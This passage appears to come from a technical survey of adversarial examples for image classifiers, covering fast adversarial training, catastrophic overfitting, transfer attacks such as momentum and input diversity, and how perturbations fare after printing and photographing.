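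The least-likely-class method uses only the photograph and the network's weights to choose its target class and compute the gradient. An ambiguous photograph of a dog therefore gets the same pattern whichever label the dataset gives it, so the pattern contains no information about the label beyond what is already in the photograph. The basic iterative method uses the true label, but Kurakin and colleagues presume that the patterns it produces over many steps are too varied for the network to recognise.

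A label counts as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that uses the true label but incorrectly after one that doesn't. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014 also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Nobody had noticed these leaks because the attack caused so many errors.

Using the predicted label prevents label leaking in tests, but training with it gave only 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), a later attempt at fast training, used targeted attacks with added random noise to avoid leaking.

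### How one-step training weakens the attack

Label leaking cannot explain the 73.9% in the table, because that attack never uses the true label. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the result to gradient masking. One-step training lowers the loss on images produced by a single gradient step, and a network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change within the budget does much harm, or its loss can become so curved around each image that a single step produces a harmless change while other changes within the budget still do harm.

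In the earlier two-pixel example, with a gain of 2a + b − 0.75ab and a budget of 4, FGSM gains nothing, although an iterative attack can gain 16. One-step training would therefore treat the network as perfectly robust on this image.

Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this curvature in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On that network, the one-step attack produced only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack did, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the image was also lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.13 on the ordinary network.

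They then designed a one-step attack that gets away from the misleading gradient. It first changes every pixel value by ε/2 up or down at random, and then takes a signed step of ε/2 with the gradient at the new point. In the two-pixel example, the four possible random moves lead to these results:

| Random move | Gradient there | End point | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (4, 0) | 8 |
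| (2, −2) | (3.5, −0.5) | (4, −4) | 16 |
| (−2, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| (−2, −2) | (3.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The average gain is 7, compared with 0 for FGSM, and the attack still computes only one gradient.

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding a random first step to the one-step least-likely-class attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's gradient. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps were stronger, as usual, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the attack with a random first step.

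Attack images made on the trained network were also weaker against a network that had not been trained on such images, as the masking explanation predicts. Tramèr and colleagues tested them on an ordinary Inception v3, which misclassified 36.4% of them, compared with 42–44% of the images made on two other ordinary networks. This suggests that the trained network had not merely learned to recognise its own attack images.

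Ensemble adversarial training generates some of the training images by attacking other networks whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot weaken those attacks by distorting the loss of the network being trained. For Inception v3, the highest error rate from any transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. For the larger Inception-ResNet v2, the highest error rate from a transferred attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. Iterative white-box attacks succeeded about as often as before, so the method helps mainly against attackers who don't have the network's weights.

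Training with the random first step was not enough to protect against iterative attacks either. A small MNIST network trained this way correctly classified more than 90% of images made with the attack used in training, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. With θ for the network's weights, the goal is

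min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, X + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful change δ to each image, and the outer part finds the weights with the lowest loss on the changed images. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, if δ is the worst change, then an ordinary training step on X + δ also lowers the worst-case loss. If δ is a weaker change, the step may lower the loss only at X + δ, which is how one-step training fails.

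The theorem's conditions don't hold exactly for neural networks, because ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. But in the experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with an adversarial version made with PGD. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, and on CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They used one random start per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new one.

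The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and at least 89.3% under every white-box attack in the paper. An ordinary network of the same design fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. This loss of about eight points is much larger than the 0.8 points lost in the ImageNet experiment, but the resulting robustness held up against stronger attacks.

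Training on FGSM examples with the same perturbation limits gave no robustness to PGD. It worked better with smaller limits because the loss is closer to linear for small perturbations, so FGSM produces nearly the same images as PGD.

Training on adversarial examples can require a larger network than training on clean images. The smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits from clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they assigned every image to the same class. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

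This fits Kurakin and colleagues' guess that their network was too small for iterative training, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The ImageNet experiment used 1,000 classes, budgets of up to 16, no random starts, and clean images in half of each batch. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

More computation made iterative training possible on ImageNet. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes training with 30 PGD steps per update on 128 GPUs, and attributes part of its strong results to this training. Training took about 38 hours (roughly 4,900 GPU-hours) for a ResNet-101 and about 52 hours (roughly 6,700 GPU-hours) for a ResNet-152.

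### One-step training with a random start

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM but started it from a random point. The method adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, takes one signed step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to within ε. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8, tested with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts. All five runs used the same techniques for faster training.

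| Training attack | Clean | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that their method is as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD, but PGD is 4.6 points better in Wong and colleagues' own table. They trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' code took almost 5,000 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that difference came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also let PGD reach 45% in 17 minutes.

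The robustness is real, at least on small networks. For an MNIST network, Wong and colleagues used an exact method that proves whether any harmful change exists within the budget, so gradient masking cannot affect the result. At ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, the method certified 96.8% of images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

They explain the effect of the random start by arguing that training has to cover the whole range of allowed changes. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε. Tramèr and colleagues' randomised step changes each value by 0 or ε, as all four end points in the two-pixel table show. A uniform random start also produces the values in between. But a step of 2ε pushes every value to the edge of the budget again, and robustness fell to zero with that step. Tramèr and colleagues later added a note to their paper calling the result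 surprising.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four GPUs. Its accuracy was 60.9% on clean images and 43.4% under PGD at ε = 2. A second network had 55.5% accuracy on clean images and 30.2% under PGD at ε = 4.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in Wong and colleagues' table come from a sudden collapse that they named catastrophic overfitting. A network gains robustness for a while, then loses nearly all of it within one or a few epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under the one-step training attack rises at the same time, so the collapse looks like an improvement in the training log.

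The collapse can come early or late in training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed around epoch 13, and one-step DeepFool training also collapsed. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports a collapse around epoch 30 for plain FGSM and around epoch 180 with Wong and colleagues' random start. In that experiment, the random start only delayed the collapse, and a short training run would have ended before it happened.

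Researchers agree that the loss suddenly becomes much less linear around the images and that FGSM stops finding harmful changes, according to the summary of earlier work in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022). They agree less about the cause. *ZeroGrad* (2021) points to very small gradient entries. FGSM gives an entry of 0.000001 the same full step as an entry of 0.1, even though a slight change in the weights can reverse the smaller entry's sign. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the attack pattern to a weak backdoor trigger, a hidden mark that determines a network's answer. This explanation is similar to Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking.

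Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse of robustness almost batch by batch during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero. It began to drop 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, which is too little warning for anyone who checks only once per epoch.

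Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, but robustness fell by 69–77%. A network can therefore move from the robust solution to the masked one with almost no change in the loss, and minimizing the loss does not push it back.

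A weak iterative attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of size 2 while accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed. The three steps cover a distance of only 6, less than the budget of 8. When training on one-step examples, it is safer to run at least 10 steps of PGD on held-out images after every epoch and keep the weights that do best.

Many methods try to prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, including methods that add randomness to the attack and methods that adapt its step size. Another approach, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

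1 − cos(∇_X J(X, y), ∇_X J(X + δ, y))

where δ is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at both places, which is the condition FGSM needs to work well.

### Fast methods compared

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and training data differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty of them under the same conditions, with three runs each at ε = 8. The table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack and the training time for six of them. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

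| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 | 14.9% | 135 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 | 10.2% | 255 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 | 17.0% | 476 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero on this benchmark because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, removes label information during training.

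Pan and Yao write that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. All the fast methods in the benchmark use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row. By that comparison, the best fast methods are about as accurate as PGD and take roughly 40% of the time. But some are unreliable. NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet, and FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across CIFAR-10 runs.

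Pan later combined a one-step method with a safeguard against collapse. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value, training resets the weights to their running average. The method scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. No run collapsed, whereas two of four CIFAR-10 runs had collapsed without the safeguard.

There is little evidence for the safeguard itself. It was triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on Tiny-ImageNet, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also needs a robust average to return to, and in plain FGSM training the average eventually loses its robustness too.

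### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

One-step training seems to be much safer when the network starts out robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted an adversarially trained Swin transformer, an image network, to new datasets. Fine-tuning all its weights on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, took 2.3 hours with clean images and 13.5 hours with 7-step PGD.

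Training with plain FGSM took about a quarter as long as training with PGD, as expected, because PGD needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, while FGSM needs one for each. Averaged over several datasets, FGSM training gave lower accuracy under PGD attack than PGD training did, by 0.39 points at ε = 4 and 1.39 points at ε = 8. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch with FGSM at ε = 8 ended with almost no robustness.

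FGSM training showed signs of collapse at ε = 12 when it updated all the weights, but stayed stable up to ε = 32 when it updated only the final classification layer. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that a network with few adjustable weights cannot reshape its loss enough to mask the gradient. At ε = 32, however, the FGSM-trained network was only about half as robust as the PGD-trained one, because a single step is a poor attack over that distance.

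Random starts and GradAlign, which help a lot in training from scratch, made almost no difference here. At ε = 8 on Caltech256, average accuracy under PGD was 53.7% for plain FGSM, 53.3% with a random start and 53.7% with GradAlign. GradAlign also took 51% more time.

These figures are each run's best results against only 10 steps of PGD, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack could lower them. The savings also leave out the original adversarial training, which has to be done once for each network.

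### ImageNet-scale training now

The computation required is still the main obstacle to adversarial training on full ImageNet. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that large-scale use "remains limited due to the substantial computational cost", and its own ImageNet experiments used 3 PGD steps per image instead of the 10 it used on smaller datasets. It tested a ResNet-50 and a wider variant at ε = 4, a quarter of the largest budget in Kurakin and colleagues' training. Compared with standard adversarial training, its method, which combines networks trained for different goals, raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points. With ordinary training, Inception v3 reached 78% on clean images in 2016, so making a network robust on ImageNet still lowers clean accuracy far more than the one-step results had suggested.

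## Attacking a model whose weights are unknown

An attacker who cannot compute the gradients of the model they want to fool (the victim model) can use another model's instead. They run an ordinary white-box attack on a network of their own (the source model) and submit the altered image to the victim. They need no access to the victim until then. The method works only if the two models make similar mistakes. Iterative attacks nearly always fool the source model, but they were worse than FGSM at fooling the victim.

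### The 2016 transfer test

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between separately trained networks. For each attack, they altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16 using one network, then classified them with another. The table shows the results for two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights.

| Attack | Source model's error rate | Transfer rate | Victim model's error rate |
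|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate covers only photographs that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. It applies to an attacker who tries each image on their own model and discards the failures. The error rates cover all 1,000 images, so the last column applies to an attacker who alters and submits every photograph.

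FGSM's transfer rate is 10 points higher than the basic iterative method's, but the victim's error rate is only one point higher under FGSM, because the basic iterative method fooled the source model more often. Out of 100 photographs, FGSM caused about 43 new errors on the source model, and 56% of those, or 24, transferred. The basic iterative method caused about 56 new errors, and 46% of those, or 26, transferred.

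Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean photographs, so the least-likely-class attack added only about 10 points to the victim's error rate, while FGSM added 30. The two measures are consistent, because the attack made the source model misclassify almost all of the 78% of photographs it had classified correctly, and 13% of 78 is about 10. The 13% may be slightly too high, since it can include photographs that the victim misclassifies without any attack.

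These figures count every wrong answer, so none of them shows how often the victim predicted the class that the attack was aiming for.

Adversarial images transferred less often to a model with a different architecture. From the same source model, the transfer rates to Inception v4 were 47% for FGSM, 33% for the basic iterative method and 9% for the least-likely-class method. All three attacks transferred better with a larger budget. Between the two copies of Inception v3, raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of transferred images by more than 20%, but increased the number that fooled the source model by less than 1%. A budget that looks sufficient in a white-box test may therefore be too small for transfer.

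Images that a model misclassifies before any attack can hide the differences between attacks. In Curl and colleagues' tests on medical images, the networks probably misclassified most of the images from the start, and all six attacks that used a single source model had black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. A transfer test should use only images that both the source and target models classify correctly.

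### Do iterative attacks overfit to the source model?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, much as a network can overfit to its training data, but did not investigate further. Their results are weak evidence for this because their basic iterative method was unusually ineffective even on the source model.

Dong and colleagues provide a better test, because their iterative attack fooled the source model almost every time. With Inception v3 as the source and ε = 16, FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of photographs and ResNet-152 on 25.3%, while the basic iterative method fooled them on 22.8% and 16.2%. FGSM did better in 10 of the 12 pairings of ordinary networks. As Dong and colleagues increased the number of iterations from 1 to 10, the basic iterative method's success rate on other networks gradually fell.

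If the attack overfits to one network, attacking several together should help, because they are less likely to share the same quirks. Dong and colleagues made images using three networks at once and tested them on a fourth, holding out each of the four in turn. The basic iterative method now beat FGSM on all four, fooling the held-out network 43.5% to 72.1% of the time, compared with 35.9% to 45.7% for FGSM. This is good evidence for overfitting, because extra iterations would hurt here too if iteration itself were the problem.

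The size of the change may also affect how well an attack transfers. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while the steps of an iterative attack partly cancel out and produce a smaller total change. Dong and colleagues mention that a greater Euclidean length may help transfer. When they limited the Euclidean length instead of the maximum norm, the iterative attack beat the one-step attack in 6 of the 12 pairings. FGSM's advantage therefore depends partly on how the attacker measures the change.

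### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to base each step on all the gradients so far:

g_{N+1} = μ·g_N + ∇_X J(X_N, y) / ‖∇_X J(X_N, y)‖₁

X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N + α·sign(g_{N+1})}

The running total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps very large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. With μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and with μ = 1, which transferred best, it weights all past gradients equally.

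Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, then −1, then 2. The basic iterative method raises the value, lowers it and raises it again, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the momentum attack raises the value all three times despite the negative second gradient, and uses more of the budget. Dong and colleagues found that successive changes pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it, and argue that this helps the attack escape regions where only the source model makes a mistake.

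Adding momentum requires no extra gradient computations. At ε = 16 and with 10 iterations, it raised the share of adversarial images made on Inception v3 that also fooled Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. For ResNet-152, the share rose from 16.2% to 35.6%. Dong and colleagues won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests in the NIPS 2017 competition by using momentum on several source models at once.

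### Random resizing

The attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* varies the image before computing each gradient:

X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N + α·sign(∇_X J(T(X_N; p), y))}

With probability p, the function T resizes the image to a random width and height of 299 to 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330 × 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Backpropagation runs through the resizing, so the gradient still has one entry for each original pixel value. The aim is the same as in data augmentation, where random changes to the training photographs keep a network from relying on accidental details.

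The paper compares this with momentum, using Kurakin and colleagues' original step size and iteration rule, ε = 15 and p = 0.5. The table shows how often images made on Inception v3 fooled four other networks. The last of these was trained with ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues' defence against transferred images.

| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
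|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Basic iterative | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| With resizing | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| With momentum | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| With both | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

On the three ordinary networks, either change alone more than doubled the basic iterative method's success rate. The two changes together more than quadrupled it on all four networks. All the iterative versions fooled the source model 99.9% of the time, so a white-box test would have shown no difference between them.

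Raising p improves transfer but can weaken the attack on the source model, because the attack computes fewer gradients on the unresized image. When the target model is unlike any of the attacker's own networks, the paper recommends p = 1.

### Smoothing the gradient over shifts

An attack can also aim for an image that still works when it moves a few pixels in any direction. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, start from a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies of the image:

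Σ w_ij·J(T_ij(X), y)

where T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. With shifts of up to k pixels each way there are (2k + 1)² copies, so k = 10 would require 441 gradients per iteration.

They reduce this to one by assuming that a convolutional network, which treats an object much the same wherever it appears, has nearly the same gradient for a slightly shifted image. Every term in the sum then contributes the same gradient, shifted back by a different amount. Adding the shifted copies together blurs the gradient:

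X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N + α·sign(W ∗ ∇_X J(X_N, y))}

W is a small grid of weights, usually largest in the middle, and ∗ replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours.

Suppose three neighbouring gradient entries in a row of pixels are 3, −1 and 3, and the smoothing weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The smoothed middle entry is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1, so the attack brightens the middle pixel instead of darkening it. The resulting pattern has larger patches and less fine detail.

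The method is designed to attack defended models, which often base their predictions on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. The strongest version in the paper fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, using only adversarial images made using other models.

### Averaging over several source models

To attack K networks at once, Dong and colleagues averaged their logits:

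l(X) = w₁·l₁(X) + … + w_K·l_K(X)

The attack averages the source networks' logits, using weights that add up to 1, and computes the usual cross-entropy loss from the result. Each iteration takes one gradient per network, so three source networks triple the computation. The networks must number their classes in the same order, and a network with unusually large logits will dominate an equally weighted average.

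Using several source models instead of one makes the attack much more successful. With the same budget and number of iterations, the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 on 26.7% to 37.8% of photographs when it used one of the other three ordinary networks as the source. With all three as sources, it succeeded on 72.1%, and momentum raised this to 87.9%. Averaging the networks' probabilities or losses instead of their logits was less effective, with a success rate of about 63% without momentum.

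Networks with ensemble adversarial training were harder to fool. With six source models and 20 iterations, the basic iterative method fooled them on 9.9% to 18.7% of photographs and the momentum version on 23.3% to 40.3%. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, adding random resizing to a six-model momentum attack raised its success rate on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from 15.8% to 39.4%. Ensemble adversarial training still protects against transferred images, but much less than it appears to in tests with plain FGSM or the basic iterative method.

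These results show that an iterative attack with momentum or several source models transfers much better than FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues' companion paper advised that one-step attacks are best for black-box use, which was reasonable for the attacks they compared but no longer holds.

### Making another model predict a chosen class

Untargeted images transfer more easily than targeted ones because different networks often confuse the same similar classes. A targeted image transfers only if the direction that leads to the chosen class on the source model also leads to that class on the victim model.

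Dong and colleagues tested targeted attacks on unseen models using six source models and ε = 48, three times their usual limit. The basic iterative method reached the target more than 99% of the time on the source models, but only 3.3% to 9.0% of the time on an unseen, ordinarily trained network. Adding momentum raised the latter rate to between 11.4% and 17.6%. Both attacks stayed below 1% on adversarially trained networks. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an average targeted transfer rate of 0.02 in its own experiment, with no starting image above 0.6.

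Zhao, Liu and Larson designed their logit loss, −z_t, for this problem, because its gradient does not shrink as the target class becomes likely. Wang and colleagues tested this loss in their 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, with 300 iterations, ε = 16 and ResNet-50 as the only source model. The attack produced the target class on 19.4% of images for Inception v3 and 22.8% for VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The Inception v3 result is slightly higher than Dong and colleagues' momentum attack achieved with six source models and an ε three times as large. The improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the attack also ran 15 times as many iterations.

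The benchmark probably understates how effective this loss can be. The attack reached its target on only 57.2% of images for ResNet-50 itself, where several other targeted attacks scored at least 97%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) treats cross-entropy as the weaker starting point, yet even that loss reached the target on 30.5% of images when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

The similarity between the source and target networks can matter more than the loss. With cross-entropy and ResNet-50 as the source, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports success rates of 44.9% against DenseNet-121 and 3.9% against Inception v3. Fine-tuning the finished adversarial images, with averaging during the process, raises the rates to 66.3% and 13.6%, but the gap between the two targets remains.

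The logit loss can also make other improvements less effective. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a second goal, making the whole image and a random crop of it produce similar features inside the network. The similarity score has a maximum, but the target's logit can keep growing, so the logit loss outweighs the similarity term and the gain is smaller.

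Targeted attacks transfer much better with newer methods. L2T, the strongest attack on undefended networks in the benchmark, learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each iteration. When the adversarial images were made using ResNet-50, Inception v3 assigned the target class to 79.4% of them. The rate was 41.5% for a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and uses attention instead of convolutions, and only 0.2% for an adversarially trained model.

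### The basic iterative method in the 2026 benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. Images made with the basic iterative method on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 35.8% of the time in Dong and colleagues' test and 22.0% of the time in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. The first test used ten steps of 1.6 and the second about 18 steps of 1, with nearly the same limit on the total change to each pixel.

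Wang and colleagues therefore tested more than a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework. Their untargeted tests use ε = 16 and 10 iterations, normally with ResNet-50 as the source. Their published averages include the source model, which favours iterative attacks, so the averages below leave it out. They cover three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defended systems.

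| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defended systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| Basic iterative | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Momentum and resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Momentum and smoothing | 47.9% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

The basic iterative method transfers worst of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. MEF, the best of that group, looks for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss, so that a slight difference between the models matters less. OPS averages over many random transformations and small random changes to the image.

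Smoothing the gradient helps against defences but slightly reduces transfer to ordinary networks. Smoothing raised the momentum attack's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification.

The figures for defended systems may overstate how well the attacks work, because the benchmark counts every wrong answer, whether or not the attack caused it. Even the basic iterative method scores 39.7% against the adversarially trained model, and most other attacks score between 40% and 50%. Much of each score is probably the model's error rate on clean photographs.

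Wang and colleagues also criticise how papers choose their comparisons. Some newer attacks do worse than older ones that were available for comparison. For example, VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using gradients from nearby images, averages 52.7% in the benchmark, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM average 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers on image transformations compare their attacks with momentum-style methods instead of other transformations, which makes the improvement look larger.

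The standard ResNet weights in the PyTorch library torchvision are now more robust than those used in many older papers, so a success rate measured on the old weights may not hold for the new ones. Many studies test images with fractional pixel values, although a real attacker would usually have to submit an ordinary image file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

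They also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, since many recent attacks average several gradients at each iteration. Curl and colleagues ran VMI-FGSM with its original setting of 20 nearby samples, which requires about 210 gradients over 10 iterations, compared with 10 for plain momentum. The benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients, so its ranking favours attacks that compute more gradients per iteration.

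In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode the photograph with part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, alter the encoded version and decode it. With ResNet-50 as the source, they report an average success rate of 89.9%, against 83.4% for the best of seven other attacks. The choice of comparisons matters here because their attack computes the loss on four random versions of the image in each of 150 steps. It also only penalises changes larger than ε = 16 instead of clipping them, so some pixel changes may exceed the budget.

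Shaar and colleagues also leave MEF and OPS out of their seven comparisons. With ResNet-50 as the source, both studies tested seven of the same unseen networks. On all seven, the benchmark reports a higher success rate for OPS than Shaar and colleagues report for their own attack, including 90.6% against 71.3% on ViT. The studies used different photographs, but their results are similar for the attacks they both tested, so the new attack is probably not the strongest available.

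## Whether the changes survive printing, photographing and compression

An attacker who shows an image to a camera can't set the pixel values that the classifier receives, because the printer, the lighting and the camera all alter them, sometimes by more than the attack did. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested how often adversarial images still fooled Inception v3 after being printed and photographed. This process reversed the ranking of the attacks, so the least-likely-class method, the strongest on digital files, became the weakest.

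### The photograph experiment

They placed several pairs of clean and adversarial images on each sheet, with a QR code in every corner, and printed the sheets at 600 dots per inch on an office printer. They then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, in normal indoor light and with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. Software used the QR codes to straighten each photograph and crop the images to their original size. They discarded any photograph in which the software could not find all four codes, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images. They did not adjust the attacks for the printer or the camera.

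Each combination of attack and budget had two sets of 102 images. One set was random. The other contained only images that Inception v3 classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong class and the correct class outside the top five. This second set represents an attacker who can choose which photograph to alter and test the result on the model before printing it.

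To measure the effect of the camera, they defined the destruction rate:

d = (images correct when clean, wrong after the attack, and correct again after photographing) / (images correct when clean and wrong after the attack)

Suppose a model classifies 80 clean images correctly and an attack fools it on 60 of them. If the model classifies 15 of those 60 adversarial images correctly after they are photographed, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%. The rate excludes images that the model misclassified from the start and images on which the attack failed.

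Photographing an unaltered image can also make the model misclassify it, so a low destruction rate does not prove that the attack caused all the remaining errors. The table therefore includes accuracy on photographs of the clean images. All results are for ε = 16, and the last two columns are for the random images.

| Attack | Destroyed, random | Destroyed, preselected | Clean photos correct | Altered photos correct |
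|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

The classifier correctly labeled only 1% of the randomly chosen images altered by the least-likely-class method before they were printed. After they were printed and photographed, its accuracy was 60.0%, 11 points lower than on photographs of clean images. The drop was 24 points for the basic iterative method and 43 for FGSM.

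Smaller changes were usually more fragile. At ε = 2, photographing the images undid 61.1% of the successful FGSM attacks, 71.7% of the basic iterative ones and 82.1% of the least-likely-class ones. For preselected least-likely-class images at the same ε, accuracy was slightly higher on photographs of the altered images (93.1%) than on photographs of the clean ones (92.2%), so the attack had no measurable effect.

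The samples are small. The 71.1% and 60.0% correspond to 64 and 54 correct answers out of 90 usable images. Each destruction rate for random images is based on roughly 50 to 70 successful attacks, so the 40.4% has a standard error of about 7 points. The gaps between the three attacks are too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but small differences between budgets could be.

### Why confident successes were more fragile

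Preselection helped FGSM but made both iterative attacks more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which the camera disturbs. Selecting for confidence would favor the images that depend most on those combinations. FGSM takes one coarse step and cannot fine-tune its changes, so high confidence is a better sign that its images will still fool the classifier after some disturbance.

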